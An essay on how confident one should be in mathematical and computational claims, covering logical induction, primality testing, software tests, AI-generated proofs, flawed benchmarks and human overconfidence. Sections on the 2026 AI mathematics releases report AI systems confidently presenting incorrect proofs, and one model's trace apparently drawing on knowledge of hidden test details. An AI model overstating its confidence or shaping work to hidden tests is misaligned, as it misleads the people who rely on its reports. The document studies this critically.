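A mathematician can apply the same test to herself. Suppose she is 60 per cent confident in a theorem and says she will be 90 per cent confident after reading the proof. If she is sure of this, she should already be 90 per cent confident. But she may instead think there is a one in three chance that she will find a fatal mistake and drop to zero. Her expected credence is then 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0 = 0.6, which matches her current confidence.

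A credence can pass this test and still be unreasonable. For example, someone passes if they give "the next digit is a 7" a credence of 50 per cent for no reason and expect to end at 0 or 100 per cent with equal probability.

### Why the theorems cannot check today's number

Nearly all these results show that something will eventually be true, or that an error shrinks to zero as the days go on, but they give no useful date. Garrabrant and colleagues say that the known bounds on the speed of convergence are poor, and they call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

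"Logical Induction" also proves that changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether the criterion holds. A logical inductor would still be one if every price were set to 0 on day 23. So if someone reports a credence of 70 per cent in a theorem today, we cannot use the criterion to judge whether that number is a good one. Even without such changes, a logical inductor can have very strange early prices. In one of the paper's examples, the price of "φ and ψ" on day 17 is 0.12 and the price of ψ alone is 0.01. Dividing the first by the second, the usual way to find the probability of φ given ψ, gives 1,200 per cent.

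The theorem about digits gives only indirect support for a credence of 10 per cent in "digit 10^100 of pi is a 7". It shows that, if the digits are hard to predict, a reasoner who keeps pricing such claims at some other level will eventually lose money without limit. This seems a good reason to adopt 10 per cent as a policy, but departing from it once would not violate the criterion.

Judging the reasoner by her record instead doesn't always work. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a list whose first sentence states that a certain remote digit of pi is even. The next ten sentences all depend on whether a second digit is even, the next hundred on a third, and so on, with each group ten times larger than the last. A reasoner who can't predict any of these digits should put every sentence at 50 per cent. But the tenth group contains a billion sentences, which are all true or all false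 together. If they are true, at least 90 per cent of the sentences up to that point are true, and her calibration looks terrible. If the next group is false, most of the sentences so far are false, and her calibration looks terrible again. This is an extreme version of the worry that errors on different questions may not be independent.

In 2014 Yitang Zhang published a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than a fixed bound. The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2. Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to become more confident in the conjecture after Zhang's proof, and they open their paper by asking how much more. Logical induction does not provide a figure. Their algorithm also has no way to direct its computation toward a chosen question, which they leave as an open problem.

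David Corfield makes a related complaint in a comment on Yuan's post. He thinks one of the most interesting parts of the subject is what gives a mathematician a reasoned degree of belief in a particular conjecture, and he expects to learn very little about this from logical induction. He quotes the mathematician John Morgan on the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about three-dimensional spaces that was then unproved. According to Morgan, experts had no consensus about whether it was true until William Thurston proposed a broader conjecture that included it. The evidence for the broader conjecture did not bear directly on Poincaré's, but experts came to believe both.

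Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, replied that a logical inductor does learn some analogies. Suppose an efficient program can list pairs of hard sentences, and in most pairs the sentences are either both true or both false. The prices within each pair will then become close, except where the market can do better by separating them. Mike Shulman, another commenter, doubted that many of the analogies mathematicians use would fit this pattern, and Benson-Tilsen agreed. But he added that if people have a repeatable procedure for making good mathematical guesses, an efficient trader could presumably follow it, and the prices would eventually have to be at least as accurate as their guesses.

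This seems a fair answer to the charge that logical induction leaves out mathematical insight, but it doesn't help with Morgan's example. The experts were deciding how much to believe one conjecture at one time, and they could not use a guarantee about the long run to work out whether Thurston's work should raise their confidence from 50 per cent to 60 or to 90. Yuan replies that the theory is about how an ideal reasoner with limited computing power ought to think, and that how human mathematicians use analogy is probably more a question for cognitive science.

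The algorithm also gives little insight into why a price moved. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, concede that their logical inductor's belief updates are not very transparent, and they leave room for a more principled account of individual updates. Pettigrew's later rule is much clearer on this point, as his truth-table example showed, but it lets a believer start with almost any weights on the possibilities. If she starts with a credence of 90 per cent that the digit is a 7, she cannot learn from the rule that 10 per cent would have been better.

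## Updating on partial checks of primes, code and proofs

The person who calculated pi term by term ended up certain that the fourth decimal is 5, but she was assuming that she had made no arithmetic mistakes. David Hume thought that nobody is entitled to assume this. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he wrote that the rules of mathematics are certain but the people who apply them make mistakes. He argued that anyone who has just finished a proof should therefore consider how often her reasoning has misled her before and how complicated the question is, and concluded that "all knowledge degenerates into probability".

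Hume also described how confidence recovers. A mathematician becomes surer of a proof each time she goes over it, surer still when her friends approve of it, and surest when scholars everywhere accept it. Merchants arrange their accounts so that mistakes are easier to catch, rather than relying only on their accountant's skill.

Bayes' rule gives the size of such an increase. Suppose an accountant adds up long columns correctly nine times in ten, and a second pass would expose four in five wrong totals and never reject a correct one. A correct total is then five times as likely as a wrong one to survive the second pass, so if she finds no error, the odds that her total is correct rise from 9:1 to 45:1, a probability of about 98 per cent. A third pass probably adds less, because she may misread the same figure every time. A friend is less likely to repeat her mistake, which may be why the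 approval of friends counts for more.

Hume then argued that the accountant should doubt her estimate of her own reliability, then doubt that second judgment, and so on until no confidence remains. *Scepticism with regard to Reason* quotes the philosopher David Stove, who called this "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius". An endless series of reductions can have a small total. If the first doubt lowers her confidence by one percentage point, and each later doubt lowers it by a tenth as much as the one before, she will never lose as much as 1.2 points. A doubt about an estimate also doesn't have to lower it. If she thinks her success rate is equally likely to be 85 or 95 per cent, her credence in the total should still be 90 per cent.

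Hume's first step doesn't depend on this regress. *Hume's Pivotal Argument* treats the step separately and notes that one can dispute whether it covers self-evident judgments. The step does seem to cover long calculations, computer programs and research proofs. In all of these, as with the formula for the surface of a cone, how much a successful check should raise confidence depends on how often a wrong answer would have passed it.

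### Five passes of a primality test

Software that generates encryption keys often needs a prime number about 300 digits long. Searching for the factors of such a number would take too long, so the software usually relies on a quicker check, such as the Miller-Rabin test.

For example, to test 91, the tester subtracts 1 to get 90, which is 2 × 45. The tester then picks a number called a *base*, raises it to the power of 45, and finds the remainder on division by 91. If 91 were prime, this remainder would have to be 1 or 90, because its square would have to leave a remainder of 1, and for a prime no other remainders do that. With base 10 the remainder is 90, so 91 passes. With base 2 it is 57, so 91 is not prime (it is 7 × 13). If the number minus 1 can be halved more than once, the test uses the same idea with some further squaring.

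A prime passes with every base. An odd number that is not prime can pass with some bases, but mathematicians have proved that any such number above 9 passes with at most a quarter of all the bases. For example, 91 passes with 16 of the 88 bases from 2 to 89.

Suppose a program picks a random odd number near 2^1024 and the number passes the Miller-Rabin test with five randomly chosen bases. A composite number, meaning one that is not prime, would do this with a probability of at most (1/4)^5, or 1 in 1,024. That bound alone does not make the number 99.9 per cent likely to be prime, because the probability that a number which has passed is composite can differ from the probability that a composite number passes.

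That also depends on how common primes are. Near 2^1024, only about one odd number in 355 is prime, so the odds start at 1 to 354. Five passes multiply them by at least 1,024:

1,024 / 354 ≈ 2.9

Odds of 2.9 to 1 equal a probability of about 74 per cent. Among 355,000 such numbers, the roughly 1,000 primes would all pass, and up to 346 composites might too.

| Bases passed | Probability that the number is prime |
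|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 1 | at least 1.1% |
| 3 | at least 15% |
| 5 | at least 74% |
| 10 | at least 99.97% |

The 74 per cent figure is a lower bound because it treats every composite as the worst case. Most large composites pass with far fewer than a quarter of the bases. In 1993 Ivan Damgård, Peter Landrock and Carl Pomerance proved a bound which implies that a randomly chosen 1,024-bit number that passes once has less than a one in a trillion chance of being composite. Someone who knew only the one-quarter limit should move from "at least 74 per cent" to almost certain on learning of this theorem.

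A stranger who supplies a number may have built it to pass the test, so the later theorem and the starting odds of 1 to 354 don't apply. The one-quarter limit still applies, as long as the tester picks the bases at random after receiving the number.

As with the spinner that picked a digit of pi, the chance comes from drawing the base at random, not from the number. If a program always used the same five bases, an attacker could look for a composite that passes with all of them, and the one-quarter limit would give no protection.

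### Ten passed tests and a sorting function

The programmer with the sorting function can make a similar calculation, but she has no theorem about how often a faulty function will pass. Her ten tests show that the function gives the right output on those ten lists, but not that it meets its *specification*, which requires it to sort every list of whole numbers from smallest to largest. A function that only stored the ten expected outputs would pass all ten tests.

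Suppose she gives the function a 50 per cent probability of meeting its specification before testing it, and it then passes on ten random lists. How confident she should now be depends on how she thinks a faulty version would behave.

| If the function is faulty, it fails on | Probability that a faulty function passes all ten | Her credence that it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| half of such lists | 0.1% | 99.9% |
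| one such list in ten | 35% | 74% |
| only the empty list, which she has not tried | 100% | 50% |

Usually she will not know which row applies. If she thinks the first and last kinds of fault are equally likely, her confidence that the code is correct should be about 67 per cent after ten passes. A thousand more passes on random lists would leave it there, because those tests can only help rule out a fault she has already almost ruled out. One pass on the empty list would raise it above 99.9 per cent.

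The number of passed tests is a poor guide to how sure someone should be. With Miller-Rabin, every composite fails for at least three quarters of the bases, so testing more random bases always helps. A faulty function, however, may fail on only one input in a trillion and so pass many random tests. A proof that the function meets its specification would cover every input, but someone would then need to decide how much to trust the proof.

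### Unformalised proofs

An ordinary mathematical proof uses prose and symbols and leaves many small steps to the reader. A journal may send it to referees, who look for gaps. A machine-checked proof spells out the argument in a language such as Lean, and a computer checks that each step follows from the rules. Franklin's evidence for conjectures comes from checked cases, but confidence in a claimed proof depends mostly on how likely it is that a bad proof would look like this one.

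This became a practical problem for many mathematicians in October 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was releasing results from an unreleased model. The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports OpenAI's warning that some results without a Lean proof could contain problems. About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

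OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. That is only 0.4 per cent of the 722, but it is weak evidence of how many contain errors, since mathematicians had hardly had time to read them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that all three came from a group without Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but thought that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. His estimate is probably the best short guide for a reader who picks a manuscript without a Lean proof, although "most" could mean 60 per cent or 95.

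The withdrawals also show why a reader should not treat related manuscripts as independent. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), one sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. Suppose a reader had been 90 per cent confident in the first paper, and 95 per cent confident in each of the others if the first was right. If the other two could not be right unless the first was, she should have been about 86 per cent confident in each of them, and 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 81 per cent, confident that all three were right. Multiplying her confidence in each paper as if the three were independent gives only 66 per cent, and greatly understates the chance that all three would fail together.

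It would help to know how often the model produces a convincing proof that is wrong. Mowshowitz quotes an instruction telling it to resolve each problem and present a full solution even if the problem was open. A model told this may produce something that looks like a proof whether or not it has found one. OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems, and Sutherland wants the company to also publish the ones the model failed to solve. These would help readers judge its success rate and how OpenAI chose what to release.

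An earlier test suggests that a confident tone can be almost no evidence that a proof is correct. A group of mathematicians created First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions they had not published. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that the mathematicians found that AI systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review. If a system sounds equally confident about good and bad proofs, its confidence does not change the odds that a proof is correct. A reader who knew only this record would give the next proof about a 20 per cent chance of being correct, however confident the system sounded.

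Ten problems are too few to estimate that figure precisely, and newer models may do much better. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes an internal model's attempts at the same problems and says that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that at least five of the ten attempts were likely correct after experts had commented, but that one OpenAI had earlier been confident about turned out to be wrong.

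### What readers and machines can check

Suppose a reader is 80 per cent confident in a proof, and a referee who would catch a serious error 70 per cent of the time finds none. Her credence should rise to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.93

This assumes that the referee could follow the argument. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a mathematician looked at one of the October manuscripts, on a favourite problem of his, and found it unintelligible. A referee who couldn't follow a proof might also report finding no error, but this should hardly raise anyone's confidence.

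The same article reports that when its author asked GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, about the manuscripts, the model described at least one high-profile result as "a serious hallucination". How much this should lower a reader's confidence depends on how often the model says the same of correct proofs. If it rejects 80 per cent of bad proofs and 50 per cent of good ones, a reader who was 80 per cent confident that a proof was correct should fall only to about 71 per cent after a rejection.

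A Lean proof removes most of the doubt about individual steps, but it does not guarantee that the formal statement means what its author intended, because a proof of the wrong statement can pass every check. *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of open problems written in Lean, asks contributors on its Reservoir page to fix "misformalisations", or incorrect formal statements.

The Lean proof may also differ from the paper published with it. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations for fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that the two did not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A reader could therefore be very confident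 that the problem is solved but much less confident in the paper's argument.

Checking everything by machine would take a lot of work. The research organisation Epoch AI reports that when another OpenAI model resolved a conjecture by Paul Erdős, the written proof was 18 pages but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it needed an earlier result that nobody had formalised.

Outsiders sometimes have no proof to check. In late October OpenAI announced that a model had proved that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe subatomic particles, has a sound mathematical basis. The company kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it. Until they release it, outsiders have to base their confidence on how often similar announcements have turned out to be right.

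### When the answer key is wrong

To check whether someone's confidence is calibrated, a grader needs to know which answers are correct. A grader can usually check quiz answers against a reference such as an atlas, but the answer key for code or advanced mathematics may contain more errors than the answers being graded.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real open-source projects. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and its answer counts as correct only if it passes tests the model has not seen. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of the 138.

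In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", but the description never mentioned that name. A model could fix the fault and still fail the tests because it had chosen another name. In another case, the description covered one fault but the tests covered three.

OpenAI audited the problems that a strong model often failed, and bad tests are one reason for failing, so the 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole set. The broken problems number about 82, or at least 16 per cent of the 500. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken too.

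Suppose a model writes 100 functions, gives each a 90 per cent chance of being correct, and 90 of them meet their specifications. The model is perfectly calibrated on this set. But the tests reject all ten faulty functions and wrongly reject 30 correct ones, so only 60 pass. Judged by the tests, the model looks badly overconfident, while another model that gave the same functions a 60 per cent chance would look perfectly calibrated.

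| Confidence in each function | Average Brier score with a correct key | Average Brier score with the faulty tests |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.18 | 0.24 |

Lower scores are better, so the faulty tests reverse the ranking. The Brier score is still strictly proper, but it now rewards a model for reporting how likely its code is to pass the tests rather than how likely it is to be correct. Any measurement of a model's confidence in its code has this problem if it uses tests to judge correctness. If the tests are too lenient, they pass incorrect code, and an overconfident model can look well calibrated.

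A model may also have information about the answer key. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not, and the model's reasoning trace included that parameter and the software version that might have introduced it. A model with this information can reasonably be more confident that its code will pass the tests, but not that the code meets the description.

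Mathematics benchmarks have similar trouble, even when each problem has a single final answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) accompanied an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, its collection of very hard problems. A model that gives 95 per cent confidence to a correct answer should have a Brier loss of 0.0025, but if the answer key is wrong, the loss is 0.9025, and a model that was less sure of the same correct answer gets a better score.

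When a good solver disagrees with the answer key, that is weaker evidence against the solver than it looks. If the solver and the key are each right on 95 per cent of problems and their errors are independent, the key is about as likely as the solver to be wrong when they disagree. A grader looking for errors in the key could start with the problems where a solver with a good record was very confident but gave a different answer from the key.

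## Reading people's confidence on general-knowledge questions

General-knowledge questions are a good test of whether people's confidence matches their accuracy because the answers are easy to check. Anyone can look up the capital of Australia, whereas the answer keys for code and research mathematics contain many mistakes. Psychologists have used general-knowledge questions for decades and usually find that people are too confident, so a listener should often expect fewer than seven in ten answers given with "70 per cent" confidence to be right. Psychologists disagree about why, and the reason affects whether a listener should lower every number he hears or only the numbers on certain kinds of question.

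### The standard task

*Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) gives a typical question: does Hyderabad or Islamabad have more inhabitants? Each participant chooses a city and then states her confidence on a scale from 50 to 100 per cent. The scale starts at 50 because anyone who thinks the other city more likely should have chosen it. After many questions, the researchers group the answers by stated confidence and count how many in each group are correct. They measure overconfidence as the average confidence minus the percentage correct.

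Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) describe the usual results. When people say they are 70 per cent confident, they are right about 60 per cent of the time, and when they say 90 per cent, they are right about 75 per cent of the time. In experiments that Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1977, people were wrong on about 20 per cent of the answers they called certain, and they were willing to risk money on those answers. Suppose a quiz player takes "certain" to mean odds of at least 100 to 1, and stakes $100 to win $1 on each of a hundred such answers. If 80 are right, she wins $80 on those and loses $2,000 on the other 20.

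Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also reported in 1977 that people are most overconfident on hard questions and become underconfident on very easy ones. Part of this *hard-easy effect* follows from the scale. People who get only half the questions right will look overconfident if they ever state more than 50 per cent, while people who get every question right can't look overconfident whatever they state.

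Koriat and colleagues tested the explanation that people choose an answer first and then search their memory mainly for reasons to support it. The quiz player's 70 per cent would then be too high because she thought of reasons for Canberra and hardly looked for any against it. In one experiment, they asked participants to write down a reason against their answer before stating their confidence. According to Gigerenzer and colleagues, this lowered overconfidence by only 2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and a later replication found no effect. If one-sided searching were the main cause of overconfidence, the instruction should have reduced it more.

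### Confidence as the track record of a cue

Gigerenzer and colleagues propose that people are good at judging how reliable their knowledge usually is, and that researchers have been testing them on unusual questions. Their example is the question of whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more inhabitants. A West German student in the 1980s might remember that Heidelberg has between 100,000 and 200,000 and Bonn more than 290,000. She would then answer "Bonn" and say she was 100 per cent confident.

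If she does not remember the figures, she thinks of a wider class of cases, such as all German cities, and looks for a *cue*, a fact about a city that tends to go with its size. One good cue was whether the city had a team in the top football league. Among West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, when only one of a pair had a team, that city was larger 91 per cent of the time. This percentage is the cue's *validity*. A student who had learned it from experience would choose the city with the team and state a confidence of about 91 per cent.

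Neither Heidelberg nor Bonn had a team, so she would try other cues, starting with the most reliable, until one separated the two cities. She might eventually remember that Bonn was the national capital. Her confidence would then be the validity of that cue, which was not especially high because Bonn was small for a capital. If no cue helped, she would guess and say 50 per cent.

On this theory, "70 per cent" means that the cue behind the answer is right about 70 per cent of the time. That figure can be accurate in general but too high for a quiz. Suppose a player who is asked for the capital of Australia answers "Sydney" with 70 per cent confidence because a country's most famous city is usually its capital, and suppose this rule works for 70 per cent of countries. Her confidence matches the rule's accuracy, but quizmasters like to ask about Australia because it breaks the rule, and in a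 round full of such countries she will get far fewer than 70 per cent right. Gigerenzer and colleagues give the example of asking whether New York or Rome is farther north. Almost everyone gets this wrong, which is probably why quizmasters ask it more often than the same question about Berlin and Rome.

The first experiment tested the theory with 80 students at the University of Konstanz, who answered two sets of questions. One was an ordinary set of 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. The other asked about all 300 possible pairs of 25 cities, drawn at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants. The students stated their confidence in each answer, and after every 50 questions they estimated how many they had got right. A second experiment with 97 new students used 21 random cities. The figures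 below for that experiment come from the students who, as in the first experiment, made their estimates after every 50 questions.

| Questions | Average confidence | Correct | Students' own estimate of the share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quiz set, first experiment | 66.7% | 52.9% | about 51% |
| Random city pairs, first experiment | 70.8% | 71.7% | about 53% |
| Ordinary quiz set, second experiment | 71.0% | 56.8% | 52.0% |
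| Random city pairs, second experiment | 79.2% | 74.5% | 63.5% |

Overconfidence was about 14 percentage points on the ordinary questions in both experiments. On the random pairs, it disappeared in the first experiment and was much smaller in the second. Warning students about overconfidence made no difference. Offering a prize of 20 marks or a bottle of champagne for the best performance made them slightly more confident but no more accurate.

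Random pairs of cities are also a narrower subject than general knowledge. To check whether this explained the result, Gigerenzer and colleagues chose 50 of the city questions that were as difficult as the general-knowledge ones, and the overconfidence returned. They concluded that the selection of questions was responsible, not the subject. This check is less persuasive than the main result because they chose the 50 questions after seeing how many students had got each one right, and choosing by results can make even a well-calibrated person look overconfident. For example, someone who says 70 per cent for "red" each time she draws from a bag of seven red and three white balls is perfectly calibrated, but she will look badly overconfident if we score her mostly on the white balls.

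The last column of the table makes it hard to read these numbers as credences. In the second experiment, the students' average confidence on the ordinary questions was 71 per cent, but they expected to have got only 52 per cent right. Suppose a student with these averages treats each stated number as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the answer is right. She would pay $35.50 for 50 tickets but expect to get back only $26. Unless she is incoherent, she can't be basing her bets on both estimates.

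Gigerenzer and colleagues deny that overconfidence is an error in probability, arguing that confidence in a single answer and the share of correct answers are different kinds of thing on the frequency view of probability. They think people judge a single answer by cues about cities, but estimate how many they got right from their memory of similar tests. That may explain how a student arrives at both estimates, but she still expects to lose $9.50 on her tickets.

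Some of the students seemed aware of the conflict. In the second experiment, the researchers had told them that X per cent of their "X per cent" answers should be correct, but 67 of the 97 later estimated that fewer than 100 per cent of their "100 per cent" answers were right. In interviews, most explained that they had been completely sure of each answer but knew that some would turn out to be wrong, and did not know which ones to change.

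Asking people "How many of your answers like this one do you think are right?" can give a more or less accurate number than their stated confidence, depending on the questions. In the second experiment, it would have helped with the ordinary quiz questions, where the students' estimate was only about 5 points too low. It would have been less accurate for the random pairs, where their estimate of the total was 11 points too low and their confidence was about 5 points too high.

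If people learn from experience how valid a cue is, they should do better when they regularly find out whether they were right. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* offers some support for this. It lists expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and American weather forecasters among the people who show little or no overconfidence, and all three groups get regular feedback. Expert knowledge alone seems to help less. *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* reports that experts tested in climate science, psychological statistics and investment were less overconfident than other people, but scored about as low on a common measure of discrimination.

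### Random error in the stated number

In 1994 the psychologists Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu argued that random error can make people look overconfident even if they have no bias. Suppose a player answers 400 questions. Her information supports a confidence of 60 per cent on 100 of them, 70 per cent on 200 and 80 per cent on 100, and she gets exactly those shares right. But the confidence she states is slightly erratic. It matches what her information supports half the time, is 10 points too high a quarter of the time, and is 10 points too low a quarter of the time.

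| Number she states | How often she states it | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 60% |
| 60% | 100 | 65% |
| 70% | 150 | 70% |
| 80% | 100 | 75% |
| 90% | 25 | 80% |

Her average confidence is 70 per cent and she gets 70 per cent right, so she is not overconfident overall. But she looks overconfident if we check only her high numbers. Her information never supports 90 per cent, so whenever she says 90, her number is too high. If we instead group the questions by what her information supports, the apparent overconfidence disappears, and her average stated number in each group is exactly right.

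The students' answers about random city pairs in the first experiment look much like this. The students were underconfident at the low end of the scale and overconfident at the high end, where 90.8 per cent of the answers they gave with 100 per cent confidence were correct. On average they were neither underconfident nor overconfident, and a bias isn't necessary to explain the pattern.

Error of this kind cannot explain the 14-point gap on the ordinary questions, because errors that are too low as often as too high leave the average unchanged. The scale's lower limit of 50 per cent seems to explain very little of the gap, even though it means that someone who is purely guessing can only err upwards. Gigerenzer and colleagues tested a similar explanation in their second experiment by giving about half the students a scale from 0 to 100. These students hardly ever went below 50, and their overconfidence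 on the ordinary questions was 14.4 points, compared with 16.4 for students who used the usual scale.

If error is the main problem, a listener should treat the quiz player's stated confidence as a noisy reading and move it towards her average of 70 per cent. In the example, he should move each number halfway, so that 80 becomes 75, 60 becomes 65 and 70 stays the same. If another player is just as erratic but is usually right 90 per cent of the time, the listener should raise that player's 70, so lowering everybody's number by the same amount would be a mistake.

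### One-sided evidence and scanty evidence

Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky proposed in 1992 that people pay too much attention to the *strength* of their evidence, meaning how strongly it seems to favour one side, and too little to its *weight*, meaning how much of it there is or how reliable it is. Coins make the difference easy to calculate. Suppose someone knows that a coin lands on one of its sides 60 per cent of the time, but has no idea which side. She tosses it three times and gets three heads. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so the odds are now

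1.5³ ≈ 3.4 to 1

and she should be about 77 per cent confident. With another such coin, she tosses it twelve times and gets eight heads and four tails. Four of the heads cancel out the tails, which leaves odds of

1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1 to 1

or about 84 per cent. The second sample is better evidence although it is more mixed. Griffin and Tversky argued that people often judge such cases the other way round, because three heads out of three looks more impressive. They would then be overconfident when their evidence is one-sided but scanty, and underconfident when it is mixed but plentiful.

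Similarly, a quiz player might be very sure that Canberra is Australia's capital because she remembers one television report from outside the parliament there and nothing else about Australian politics. Her teammate might remember a dozen things, some of which favour Sydney, and feel less sure even though he has better evidence. The idea is harder to test on quiz answers than on coin tosses because nobody can count a person's memories.

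*The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat, 2012) describes an earlier experiment of Koriat's in which people who had to list four reasons for their answer were less confident than people who had to list only one. Koriat thinks this was because the further reasons were harder to find. If so, the effort of searching lowered their confidence more than the extra support raised it, which fits the claim that people neglect the weight, or amount, of evidence. But he also reports that people are more confident when a question brings more thoughts to mind, even after he controls for how much those thoughts agree, so they don't ignore the amount of evidence altogether.

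On Griffin and Tversky's view, "70 per cent" mainly reflects how one-sided the player's evidence seems to her. A listener can learn how much weight that evidence deserves by asking what the number is based on. He should probably lower the number if she mentions one vivid memory, but he may want to raise it if she describes many considerations that nearly balance.

### Why confidence follows the popular answer

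People can have some idea of which of their guesses are right even on subjects they know nothing about. In an early experiment, Koriat showed people pairs of opposites from unfamiliar languages, such as "tuun" and "luk", and asked them to match the words to "deep" and "shallow". Answers they called a totally wild guess were right 53.6 per cent of the time, compared with 65.9 per cent for answers they thought reasonably likely to be right. It was hard to see how they could judge guesses about a language they had never heard of.

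Koriat proposes that a question calls up a small sample of thoughts, such as facts, images, hunches and associations. Each thought favours one answer, and the person chooses the answer with more support. Her confidence depends on how consistently the thoughts favour it. People with similar experience draw their thoughts from much the same pool, so they tend to agree, and most of what they have picked up is true. People are therefore usually more confident when they are right, but only because the popular answer is usually right.

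In this model, the share of people who give a wrong answer can be larger than the share of thoughts that favour it. Suppose that among people who never learned the capital of Australia, 70 per cent of the thoughts that the question brings to mind favour Sydney and 30 per cent favour Canberra. Each person samples seven thoughts at random and gives the answer that most of them favour. About 87 per cent of people will then answer "Sydney".

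For people who answer "Sydney", an average of about 74 per cent of the sample supports their answer. For those who answer "Canberra", the average is only about 61 per cent, because samples that favour Canberra are unusual and rarely one-sided. About a third of all people will find six or seven thoughts in favour of Sydney, but only four in a thousand will find six or seven in favour of Canberra. If confidence follows the agreement within the sample, people who are wrong will be surer on average than people who are right.

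Koriat tested this in 1976 by including many foreign word pairs that he expected most people to match wrongly. People were more confident when they chose the majority answer, whether it was right or wrong. He found the same with 41 people and 105 general-knowledge questions, many of which he had chosen because they were deceptive. Their average confidence was 70.9 per cent when they gave the majority answer and 64.6 per cent when they gave the minority answer. The difference remained after he adjusted for how confident each person usually was, so it did not arise merely because confident people tend to choose popular answers.

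If confidence depends on a sample of thoughts, it should also predict whether a person will give the same answer next time. When the 41 people answered the questions again, they repeated 95 per cent of the answers in which they had been more confident than usual, and 74 per cent of the others. In another study, three students matched the same 84 word pairs 20 times, and they were more likely to repeat an answer if they had been confident in it at the start. Later work found similar patterns when people compared the lengths of irregular lines and gave opinions on capital punishment, where there may be no correct answer.

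So the quiz player may think that her 70 per cent is about whether Canberra is the capital when it mostly reflects how likely she is to say "Canberra" again. Koriat (2024) goes further, suggesting that confidence tracks the reliability of people's choices and only indirectly their accuracy. The same 70 per cent could then accompany a high success rate on one question and a very low one on another. This would also explain overconfidence in quizzes, because quizmasters like questions on which the popular answer is wrong.

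The behaviour is better established than the idea that people really draw samples of this kind. Koriat assumed a sample of about seven thoughts, but people he asked to list reasons for and against each answer gave just over three on average. He thinks that many thoughts are hard to put into words, which is plausible but makes the number difficult to check. He also acknowledges that other theories, including the one about cues, could predict higher confidence on questions where more people agree, and that researchers could adapt them to explain the gap between majority and minority answers.

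People's agreement is weaker evidence when they all rely on the same association. If three teammates all say "Sydney" because they associate Australia with the same opera house, their answers are not independent, and a listener should not multiply their odds together.

### "I'm sure" and "there's a chance"

People also choose different words for different kinds of uncertainty. Fox and Ülkümen (2011), in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, begin with the 2011 American raid on a compound in Pakistan. Barack Obama later described whether Osama bin Laden was living there as "a 55/45 situation". The answer was already fixed before the raid began, but the raid's success was still undetermined.

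In *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016) call uncertainty *epistemic* if it seems to come from missing knowledge and *aleatory* if it seems to come from randomness. In their view, someone who thinks the Amazon is probably longer than the Nile would more naturally say "I'm 75% sure" than "there's a 75% chance". For two tosses of a fair coin, "there's a 75% chance of at least one head" sounds more natural. A single question can involve both kinds. Someone predicting a football match may think about which team is stronger and about the effects of luck.

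In two years of articles from the *New York Times*, people tended to use words such as "sure" and "confident" for gaps in knowledge, and words such as "chance" and "likely" for randomness. People who were asked which wording sounded more natural for various events tended to choose the same way. Listeners tended to think that a speaker who said "sure" had reasoned about the particular case and had a feeling of knowing, and that one who said "chance" had considered how often such things happen.

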